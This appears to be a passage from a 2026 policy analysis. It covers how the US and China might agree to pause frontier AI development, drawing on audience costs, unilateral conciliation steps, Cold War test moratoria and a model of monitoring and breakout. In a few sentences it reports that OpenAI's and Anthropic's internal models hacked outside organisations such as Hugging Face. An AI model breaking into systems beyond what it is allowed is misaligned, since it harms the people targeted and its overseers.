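Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at real crises since 1945 for audience costs, the domestic punishment of leaders who back down from a threat, and found hardly any. They think leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they want room to manoeuvre, and that voters care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier speech. People also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat, and authoritarian opponents rarely consider a president's standing with voters. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases with some sign of audience costs, the public already wanted a hard line, so it is hard to separate anger at the bluff from anger at the policy.

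Defenders of the theory answer that the largest audience costs should be invisible, because leaders who would face them don't bluff. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders are sometimes caught bluffing, and that researchers can study what happened to them. They also suspect that surveys make a broken promise far more noticeable than ordinary news coverage would.

An arms agreement, though, is a promise to refrain, so the domestic cost of breaking one depends on how people react when a leader breaks that kind of promise. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on American respondents in which the president lost support for entering a war after promising to stay out, but lost more for staying out after threatening to go in. Stephen Chaudoin (2014) found that news of a broken trade agreement mattered most to people without firm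 views on trade, while those with firm views mostly judged the policy itself.

On this evidence, a president who broke an AI agreement would face some political penalty, but a much smaller one than the theory suggests if his supporters wanted to race anyway. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president justified a reversal with new information. A president leaving an AI pause could cite secret intelligence that China was cheating, and voters would have no way to check it.

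### Chinese audiences

China has no competitive national elections, but its leaders may still face a domestic audience. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that an autocrat faces audience costs if other members of the elite can coordinate to remove him and if foreigners can see this. She compared how targets responded to military threats after the Second World War and found that threats from most kinds of autocracy worked about as well as those from democracies. The exceptions were mainly personal dictatorships, some monarchies and new regimes, whose threats were less effective.

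China is a single-party state, so by Weeks's argument its leaders should be able to make promises that domestic elites would punish them for breaking. But that depends on elites being able to act against the leader, and Xi has removed the presidential term limit and purged many senior officials and generals. An American analyst could reasonably place him closer to the personal rulers whose threats Weeks found less credible.

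Chinese leaders may also face pressure from ordinary citizens. Jessica Chen Weiss argues that when Beijing allows nationalist protests, it shows foreign governments that it would find it hard to concede, because the protests can turn against the government and are politically damaging to suppress once they have started. Stopping protests, she argues, signals a wish to cooperate. Chinese officials allowed protests in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

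Survey experiments in China partly support the idea. Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, much as American respondents had in Tomz's work. But they approved of vague threats that the government didn't carry out, and approval also rose when the government justified its restraint by pointing to future success. In a separate experiment, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese leaders could reduce disapproval of backing down by explaining it in certain ways, such as appealing to China's peaceful character. Backing down was less popular under an American military threat.

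All of this evidence concerns territory and military crises. Nobody seems to have asked Chinese respondents how they would react if Beijing secretly broke a promise to hold back in AI. The existing results suggest that China's leaders would lose public support by looking weak, but that public opinion would do little to keep them restrained. They also suggest that Beijing could more easily defend a limit at home if it presented the limit as its own initiative rather than as a concession to Washington.

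Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, since without one people have no reliable way to learn whether a policy succeeded. If Beijing broke an AI agreement, Chinese newspapers would report it late, if at all, which would make it harder for the public to punish the government.

### Unwritten promises and secret breaches

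The understanding on human control of military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 would create almost no audience cost in either country, because the two governments published no text. Either leader could deny having promised whatever he was accused of breaking. Snyder and Borghard describe leaders escaping vague threats this way, by arguing that the other side's action was not the kind they had meant.

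A government that secretly breaches a written agreement bears no political cost until someone exposes the breach. If the political cost of exposure is 1.0 and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected cost is 0.1, which is less than the gain of 0.7 from cheating for one round. At a 75 per cent chance, the expected cost is 0.75, which exceeds the gain. The people who would have to do the forbidden work are best placed to raise the chance of exposure.

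### Whether AI company staff could hold a government to restraint

Groups with a stake in an agreement can defend it when most voters aren't paying attention. Xinyuan Dai's 2007 work on environmental agreements, cited in Bearce and Cook (2015), argues that governments comply more when the groups that want compliance have votes and good information. An AI agreement would create such groups, including inspectors, auditors and companies that make monitoring equipment. Some may exist before any agreement does, since an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

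Staff at the AI companies have shown the most interest so far. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 of them published a statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down now.

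The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By September there were more than 1,300, though they were a small part of the workforce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a rough count from the first day, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
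|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. This is valuable in a trust dilemma, but the statement produced it among researchers at Western companies and gave Washington little information about Beijing's intentions.

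Signing also required little of the signatories, none of whom promised to refuse work, resign or report a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman did not sign it (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*), but he said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). So hardly any signatory at those companies was defying an employer. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the list at the end of the first day were anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

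Staff have used that kind of power before, with mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and a few resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless it reinstated him, and it did so within days. AI researchers clearly have leverage over their employers, but in the OpenAI case they used it to keep their company running as before, and many of them own shares that a long pause would devalue.

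Their leverage over the government is weaker. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Some in the industry had made that argument for years. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang now runs AI at Meta, and VOA reports that in November 2026 he published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Trump has been more willing to repeat the earlier message about winning.

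Company staff would probably help an agreement most by exposing violations. A large forbidden training run needs many people, and over a thousand employees of these companies have already said that they worry about the speed of AI development. A government that wanted to cheat could choose a smaller team of people who weren't worried, but this would slow the project down, and the government could never be sure that everyone would keep the secret.

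### Possible equivalents in China

Chinese readers could learn about the statement from ifeng's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a news report published the next morning that described it and the companies' reactions. But no comparable statement from Chinese staff has appeared, and the employers listed in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* are American or French. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) found no sign at the time that Beijing wanted to slow down.

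In 2019 Chinese technology workers used the code-sharing site GitHub to campaign against working from nine to nine, six days a week. Several Chinese companies' web browsers blocked the page, but state media criticised these hours and the Supreme People's Court declared them illegal in 2021. The campaign concerned labour rights, which the Communist Party claims to defend. Lawfare reports that people in China can also publicly raise concerns about AI taking jobs or enabling scams, especially when they frame them as responsible governance, but that information controls make it difficult to question AI itself. Signing a petition asking Beijing to slow AI development, a national priority, would be much riskier than joining the 2019 campaign.

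Chinese companies have made their own safety promises. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), these closely resemble the ones that mostly Western companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including tests for severe threats and more openness about what models can do. Outsiders can cite these promises if a company breaks them, but the promises create no independent group that would object.

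Senior scientists are a more likely constituency. In February 2025 China set up a national AI safety network, which a later Carnegie Endowment study describes as built by leading Chinese thinkers. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024 in calling for red lines on AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. According to logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Chinese policymaking draws on scholars as well as Xi, so such people can influence policy. But they advise officials in private and have no obvious way to punish a leader who ignores them.

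The Center for American Progress suggests that the Party has its own reason to worry about AI, because a system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. It thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about a reckless American company than about Chinese ones. If so, they would gain from an agreement that restrained American companies, but their fear would do less to stop them from secretly breaking it.

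## Starting without a treaty: reciprocated unilateral steps

Retaliation, reputation and domestic politics can help sustain an agreement, but the United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI. Their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), and a treaty could take years to negotiate. One government could instead hold back slightly on its own, announce that it is doing so, and see whether the other follows.

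### Osgood's rules

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out this idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. The comparison is apt because no treaty creates an arms race. Mulford Sibley, whom Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes, pointed out that each side builds weapons on its own decision and the other responds. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, reprinted six of Osgood's rules. With the rest of his plan, they amount to this procedure:

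1. Announce a small step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The other side should not be able to predict what the step will be.
2. Take the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and make it as easy to check as possible.
3. Invite an answer, but leave its form open.
4. Keep the means of defence, including the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.
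5. Carry on for a considerable time, even if no answer comes or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
6. Take bigger risks only as the other side responds, and vary the steps, using science, trade and culture as well as weapons.
7. If the other side exploits a step, resist firmly enough to undo its gain, and then go back to the policy.

If two governments are already racing and both follow tit for tat, they will never stop, because each keeps copying the other's last move. Under GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side takes a first step of restraint without waiting for the other.

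On Gan's payoffs, a state risks little by trying a small step towards restraint. Suppose both states are racing and one moves a tenth of the way towards restraint, with payoffs changing in proportion. That state loses 0.04 a round if its rival ignores the step, and each state gains 0.15 a round if the rival matches it. At δ = 0.9, a state willing to try for one round should go ahead if it sees at least a 3 per cent chance that its rival will match the step and keep doing so. This leaves out any chance that the step would make the state taking it lose a close race.

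### Why a step has to cost something

A government with bad intentions could also take a step that requires so little sacrifice. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models this problem with two kinds of state. A trustworthy state ranks its payoffs as in a trust dilemma, and an untrustworthy one ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own kind but not the other's. The two states meet twice, with different stakes each time.

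*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side. For an untrustworthy state, these two payoffs are swapped. Both kinds get 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if the other side exploits them.

Suppose each state starts out only 20 per cent confident that the other is trustworthy, and will treat a cooperative first move as proof that it is. If the other side cooperates at first only when it is trustworthy, the expected payoffs over both meetings are as follows:

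| Stakes of the first meeting, relative to the second | Trustworthy state: cooperates first / defects first | Untrustworthy state: cooperates first / defects first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.04 / 0.18 | −0.14 / 0.36 |

With these payoffs, a cooperative first move is good evidence of a state's intentions only if the first meeting is worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the second. At 10 per cent, an untrustworthy state also cooperates, because a small sacrifice now lets it cheat when more is at stake, so the other side learns nothing. At 90 per cent, even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. At 50 per cent, only a trustworthy state cooperates. If initial confidence in the other side is only 10 per cent, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent.

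Kydd's main result is that some suitable range exists no matter how little the two sides trust each other, because an untrustworthy state always gives up more by cooperating than a trustworthy one. Offensive realist scholars doubt that real governments could ever find that range.

His result also shows a tension in Osgood's plan. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince the adversary of a real change. A safe step may not be convincing. One way to address this is to keep a small step in place, since the total sacrifice grows while the other side gives nothing in return.

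### What the laboratory shows

Psychologists tested parts of GRIT in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) had 48 people play 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a handwritten note saying, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". Others received a note saying "I will cooperate" and explaining that this was how both could earn the most points. The rest received no note.

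Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. This supports Osgood's rule against making a first step depend on a promise. Other experiments from the same period give less support to his rule on exploitation. When an opponent had answered players' penalties with equal retaliation, the players at first responded better to later promises of cooperation. The effect faded, however, and an opponent that had never retaliated did about as well.

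Yoder and Haynes also tested Kydd's model with people. As the model predicts, trustworthy players recognised each other most often when the first stakes were intermediate, but the effect was much smaller than it predicts. Even after the best signals, players remained uncertain, and many trustworthy pairs still competed. Low initial trust also did more harm than the model predicts.

The experiments show that announcements and early sacrifices can change how people read each other, contrary to a purely sceptical theory. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be between governments. Lindskold and Finch's players risked points, and their opponent was a program that did what it announced. A president has to persuade a legislature and allies, and may suspect that the other government's announcement is a trick. If laboratory players find reassurance hard with only points and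 small sums at stake, defence ministries probably find it harder.

### Kennedy's speech and the Soviet answers

President John F. Kennedy came close to carrying out GRIT in 1963, apparently without knowing it. On 10 June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers. By 20 June the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline, and they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August.

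The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had proposed a similar strategy, analysed the sequence in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). He thought it had worked almost too well, because Moscow began to offer steps of its own, which Washington had to match or lose goodwill. By the autumn, West Germany was objecting, an election year was approaching, and the administration let the process stall.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Moscow had accepted the hotline in principle in April, and Kennedy's speech announced that Khrushchev had agreed to new test-ban talks. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Neither side gave up much, either. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the year before, and the Soviet bombers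 were probably near the end of production.

An untrustworthy government would have lost little by taking both steps, so by Kydd's standard they were weak evidence of intentions. They may have mattered more because they helped create the political conditions in which both leaders could sign a test ban they already wanted.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Gorbachev declared a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 and offered to extend it if the United States stopped too. He renewed it several times and kept to it for 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that period, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

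The Reagan administration had several reasons to refuse. Some officials remembered how abruptly Khrushchev had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961. Reagan thought the Soviet Union had just finished its own tests and wanted to stop the United States from catching up. The United States was in the middle of modernising its weapons, while the Soviet programme was winding down. Officials also suspected that the moratorium was meant to hold back Reagan's planned missile defence, and a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggests that this was one of its aims. Gorbachev's private letter reached Washington only a day before the public announcement, and American officials took the moratorium for a publicity stunt. They prepared a counter-offer, inviting Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction.

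The main obstacle was Washington's doubt that Moscow was giving anything up. Secrecy mattered less, because seismic stations could detect at least the larger explosions. Washington's doubt became less reasonable each time the United States tested and the Soviet Union did not, and the moratorium eventually had some effect. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and formal talks on testing followed. Those talks led to joint measurements at each other's test sites, which settled the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

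The moratorium's importance is debatable. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, thinks that Soviet persistence began to break down Western distrust. A reply to him, *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), agrees that GRIT played a part in ending the military confrontation but points out that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Gorbachev also made much larger concessions later, including a promise in December 1988 to cut Soviet forces by half a million troops.

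### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and stand its strategic bombers down from alert. He said he would do this whatever Moscow did, and listed measures he hoped it would take. Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin did the same the next day.

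No other case fits Osgood's rules so closely, but the conditions were unusual. A failed coup in Moscow in August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and he wanted to cut spending. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of the weapons. Soviet officials estimated that their own cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Both countries had largely finished modernising their forces. Bush also had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev, and telephoned him, before announcing the offer on television. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted the offer was genuine.

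The pledges were quick to make, but they contained no inspections, and the two countries never turned the cuts in tactical weapons into a treaty. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a critic cited Russia's handling of its pledges and asked whether Americans would be satisfied with cuts of this kind in long-range weapons. The US State Department has since accused Russia of not meeting all its pledges, and without agreed data neither government can prove its case. But Gorbachev's one-year halt to nuclear tests, part of the same pledges, prompted Congress to pass a temporary halt in 1992, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since.

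Based on these cases, Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off. That makes such steps less promising for AI, which both countries are still spending heavily to advance.

Each country has also made unilateral pledges that the other did not match. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, then took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where China voted against it. Tong Zhao, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests that other governments should ask Beijing what would make its no-first-use pledge credible, rather than dismiss it.

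### Possible first steps on AI

A useful first step on AI would have to be visible to the other side and cost enough to be convincing, but not so much that an unmatched step would be dangerous:

| Step | What the other side could see | Cost if nobody matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish research on keeping AI systems under control | The papers, though not what the state holds back | Very little |
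| Brief the other side's experts on an AI accident and answer questions | The evidence presented | Embarrassment and some technical detail |
| Publish the rules for testing new models and let independent auditors check companies | The rules and the audit reports | Some secrecy, and opposition from companies |
| United States: delay a chip restriction for a fixed time | The dates, and whether Chinese firms still get the computing power | Some of the American lead in compute |
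| China: withhold the weights of any model that fails a published danger test | Whether the weights appear online, but not internal use | Some of the appeal of China's open models |
| Stop training runs above a stated size for 60 days | The announcement, and little else without inspectors | Two months of progress |

The Center for American Progress recommends publishing control research even if China doesn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use it to make their own models safer. That is a good reason to publish, but it also makes publishing weak evidence that the United States intends to cooperate, because a government planning to cheat would benefit from safer Chinese models too.

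The 60-day halt has the opposite problem. It would use up two months of a lead that Epoch AI estimated at about seven months, but Chinese officials couldn't verify it from outside and might assume the work had moved elsewhere. Inviting inspectors would make the halt far more convincing, but it would also require a much greater sacrifice.

The best candidates are probably the two steps that are each specific to one country. Outsiders could see them quickly, each government would give up something it has fought to keep, and either could reverse its step, although China could not recall weights it had already released. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for restraint on open models, and Chinese officials might see an American request for such restraint as an attack on their industry. Under GRIT, though, neither side asks for a particular concession, so each can choose the response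 it finds easiest to defend at home.

### The record in 2026

American companies have stopped training more than once this year. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. Both paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. The companies gave something up by pausing, and the pauses were public. But they paused for their own safety reasons and resumed when they were satisfied. Neither the companies nor the US government presented the pauses as offers to China or said what response would lead to further pauses. A leader can also stop alone for only so long, and Gan's study tries to calculate that limit.

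The US government has also imposed some restraint. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its model GPT-5.6. The administration exempted Chinese open models from the framework it uses for such decisions, so American models have faced tighter rules in the United States than Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress sees this as partly meeting a Chinese demand. But the framework is secret, and an order barring foreigners from a model looks to Beijing like another attempt to deny China technology.

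China has mostly offered statements. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. In a post that many observers took as China's terms for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked both sides to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition. It also said that the United States should show that rules bind its own companies before proposing them, and it raised the possibility of joint testing of dangerous capabilities. These demands are reasonable, but they are not unilateral steps, because China gives up nothing by making them.

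The two governments' positions are versions of the less effective note in Lindskold and Finch's experiment. Bessent has said that the United States can't pause because China won't, and Beijing wants Washington to prove itself first. A Chinese offer to pause would remove Bessent's stated objection.

The clearest unilateral steps this autumn have been escalations. The American chip rule of 16 November and the Chinese threat of countermeasures fit Sibley's description of how arms races grow. No exchange on AI so far fits Osgood's pattern, in which one side announces a step, invites the other to reciprocate and receives a matching response. The trade truce comes closest, but the two governments negotiated it. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* warns that volatile policy on trade and other issues is certain to affect any attempt at mutual reassurance.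 A small concession on AI could easily go unnoticed amid larger disputes.

### Whether shared interest is enough

The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments can hold serious talks on slowing AI without trusting each other, as long as both understand how severe the danger is. *Costly Signals*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper on the war in Ukraine, also argues that first steps don't require trust, citing the Black Sea grain deal and prisoner exchanges between enemies at war. MacCarthy and Schonander, borrowing a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, recommend "parallel" action, in which each side tests and secures its models for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned.

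This argument holds for steps that benefit the country taking them whatever the other side does, such as fixing a security flaw. Prisoner exchanges are also a special case, because each side can count the people coming back. A training pause, by contrast, requires each government to believe that the other would rather stop together than get ahead alone. Kydd calls this belief trust.

An American official could have this kind of trust in the Chinese Communist Party while thinking it ruthless, as long as the official believed that it feared an AI system it couldn't control. Bidgood and Revill go further and conclude that the other side will read a conciliatory step correctly only if there is already a fair amount of trust and respect. Their best example is Bush, who had dealt with Gorbachev for six years. But their cases are few, and Gorbachev's persistence after 1985 suggests that a government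 can build some of that trust by acting before it exists.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, including in the Hugging Face attack. The Center for American Progress proposed opening the September talks with a technical briefing on that attack. A frank account would embarrass an American company and the government that oversees it, so it would be harder to give than a statement of concern. It would also give Chinese officials evidence of the danger and a reason to think Washington takes it seriously.

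## Long pauses and the race to restart

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for a few weeks in 2026. An agreement between the United States and China might stop such training for years. Both countries would still know how to build advanced AI and would probably have more chips at the end of the pause than at the beginning, so either could restart, and whichever did so first might gain a long lead. A short pause barely has this problem. Arms control specialists use the term "reconstitution" for rebuilding a capability that a state has given up or frozen. Since the early 1960s they have argued about whether the possibility of reconstitution makes disarmament unstable.

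### Rearming after disarmament

In a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article on total disarmament, Schelling argued that the stability of a disarmed world would depend on how much of an advantage a country gained by rearming first. Disarmed states would still know how to make weapons, so two that went to war would begin by rearming. If a country could win by starting a few weeks before its rival, each would have reason to start at the first sign of trouble.

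He was gloomier in a 2009 essay in *Daedalus*. He imagined a dozen countries without nuclear weapons but with plans to rebuild them at a moment's notice and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to strike preemptively. Any crisis could then set off a race to rebuild, because the first country to finish a few bombs could threaten or attack the rest.

Others thought the ability to rebuild could itself keep the peace. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that nuclear powers could scrap their weapons and still deter one another, because each would know that the other could rebuild and retaliate. In the 1990s Michael Mazarr and other analysts proposed "virtual arsenals", in which states would take their weapons apart but keep the means to reassemble them. George Perkovich and James Acton considered the idea in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008). A balanced capacity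 to rebuild might reassure states that feared cheating, but it would also help a state that meant to cheat.

Everyone in this debate thinks stability depends on how much a state gains by starting to rebuild before its rival. That gain is largest when neither side has any weapons. Diminishing returns made the superpowers' rivalry more stable because one more warhead added little to an arsenal of thousands, but the first warhead in a disarmed world would add a great deal. A pause that stopped both countries just short of a decisive AI capability would put them in a similar position.

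### The test moratorium of 1958–61

No pair of nuclear powers has disarmed completely, so the closest evidence comes from a pause in testing. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The year would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open. Britain joined the offer. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. The three governments signed nothing and sent no inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to announce any test in advance, and Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not resume unless the Western powers did.

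In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting, without effect. Moscow announced the decision at the end of August and tested on 1 September. Over the next two months it set off more than 50 nuclear explosions, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but only with small underground tests. It did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union restarted.

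The Soviet Union was better prepared to resume testing. It chose the date and had a full series ready, while the United States had to rebuild the organisation that ran large tests. In a March 1962 speech, Kennedy ruled out another moratorium without inspections. He also rejected staying ready to test during a moratorium, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen. An AI pause would face the same difficulty. American researchers could leave for other work after a year or two of waiting, and a government able to order its scientists to stay would have an advantage.

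The moratorium still lasted almost three years with very little to sustain it, and its end did not give the Soviet Union a decisive lead. In 1963 the two governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere for good. The American military chiefs supported that treaty on conditions that included keeping the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The United States therefore paid to keep aircraft and a Pacific base ready for atmospheric tests, which it never carried out.

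### The threat to restart

Gan's study, the source of the running payoffs, asks how long each country could rely on the other's ability to restart. It writes the four payoffs as formulas:

C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c

S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Y is the value of survival (1 in the example) and Z is the value of full strategic control (4). χ is a country's share of control if neither side wins outright (one half). The cost of developing AI is c (0.8), and the cost of pausing is d (0.2). The chance of catastrophe is p₀ (10 per cent) if neither country goes ahead, p₁ (20 per cent) if one does and p₂ (40 per cent) if both do.

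The game covers one stretch of a pause between two public reviews, and it runs in this order:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring.
3. Each country either pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, monitoring finds proof at an average rate of m times a month. If proof arrives within the victim's response window, w, the victim can restart or keep waiting.

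A restart gives both countries the race payoff, R. If no proof arrives in time, or if the victim waits anyway, the cheat gets T and the victim gets S.

The threat to restart is credible only if R is above S, which the formulas turn into

(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the strategic control that the victim wins back by restarting, multiplied by the chance that it survives the race. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else it values. In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the victim would restart. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53 per cent and nothing else changed, the victim would do better to wait, and a cheat could expect it to do so.

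#### Two bounds on monitoring

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. Proof arrives in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that expects its rival to comply will therefore comply too if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R,

which is the same as m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Put another way, the chance of catching a breach in time must be at least 32 per cent, the same figure that set the minimum discount factor for the grim strategy.

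Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. Each gains C − R = 1.5 from a mutual pause, so neither will pay more than that, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

An agreement can satisfy both bounds only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, which requires a response window w of at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breach would cost more than the pause is worth.

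This is weak deterrence. With a window of 12 months, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breach, so a country that tried one would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It holds back only because being caught would harm it enough to make a breach no better than complying. Even if both countries spent the maximum on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A defence ministry that plans for worst cases would probably want more assurance than the pause needs to hold in this game.

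### Why the window shrinks

In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In Gan's calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start comes from learning what the leader has already done. The closer the follower gets, the less there is left to learn, and the more it has to rely on its own, slower research.

During a pause that both sides keep, neither model improves, so the gap in capability stays the same. But the chips pile up. The calibration assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so a country's capacity for research doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips to work with and catches up sooner:

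| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that no level of monitoring both deters cheating and is worth buying. A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' models would see no change throughout. A fixed detection standard can also become inadequate. A system that finds a breach within ten months is good enough at the start of the pause, but too slow by month 12, when the follower could overtake in 8.61 months.

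The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
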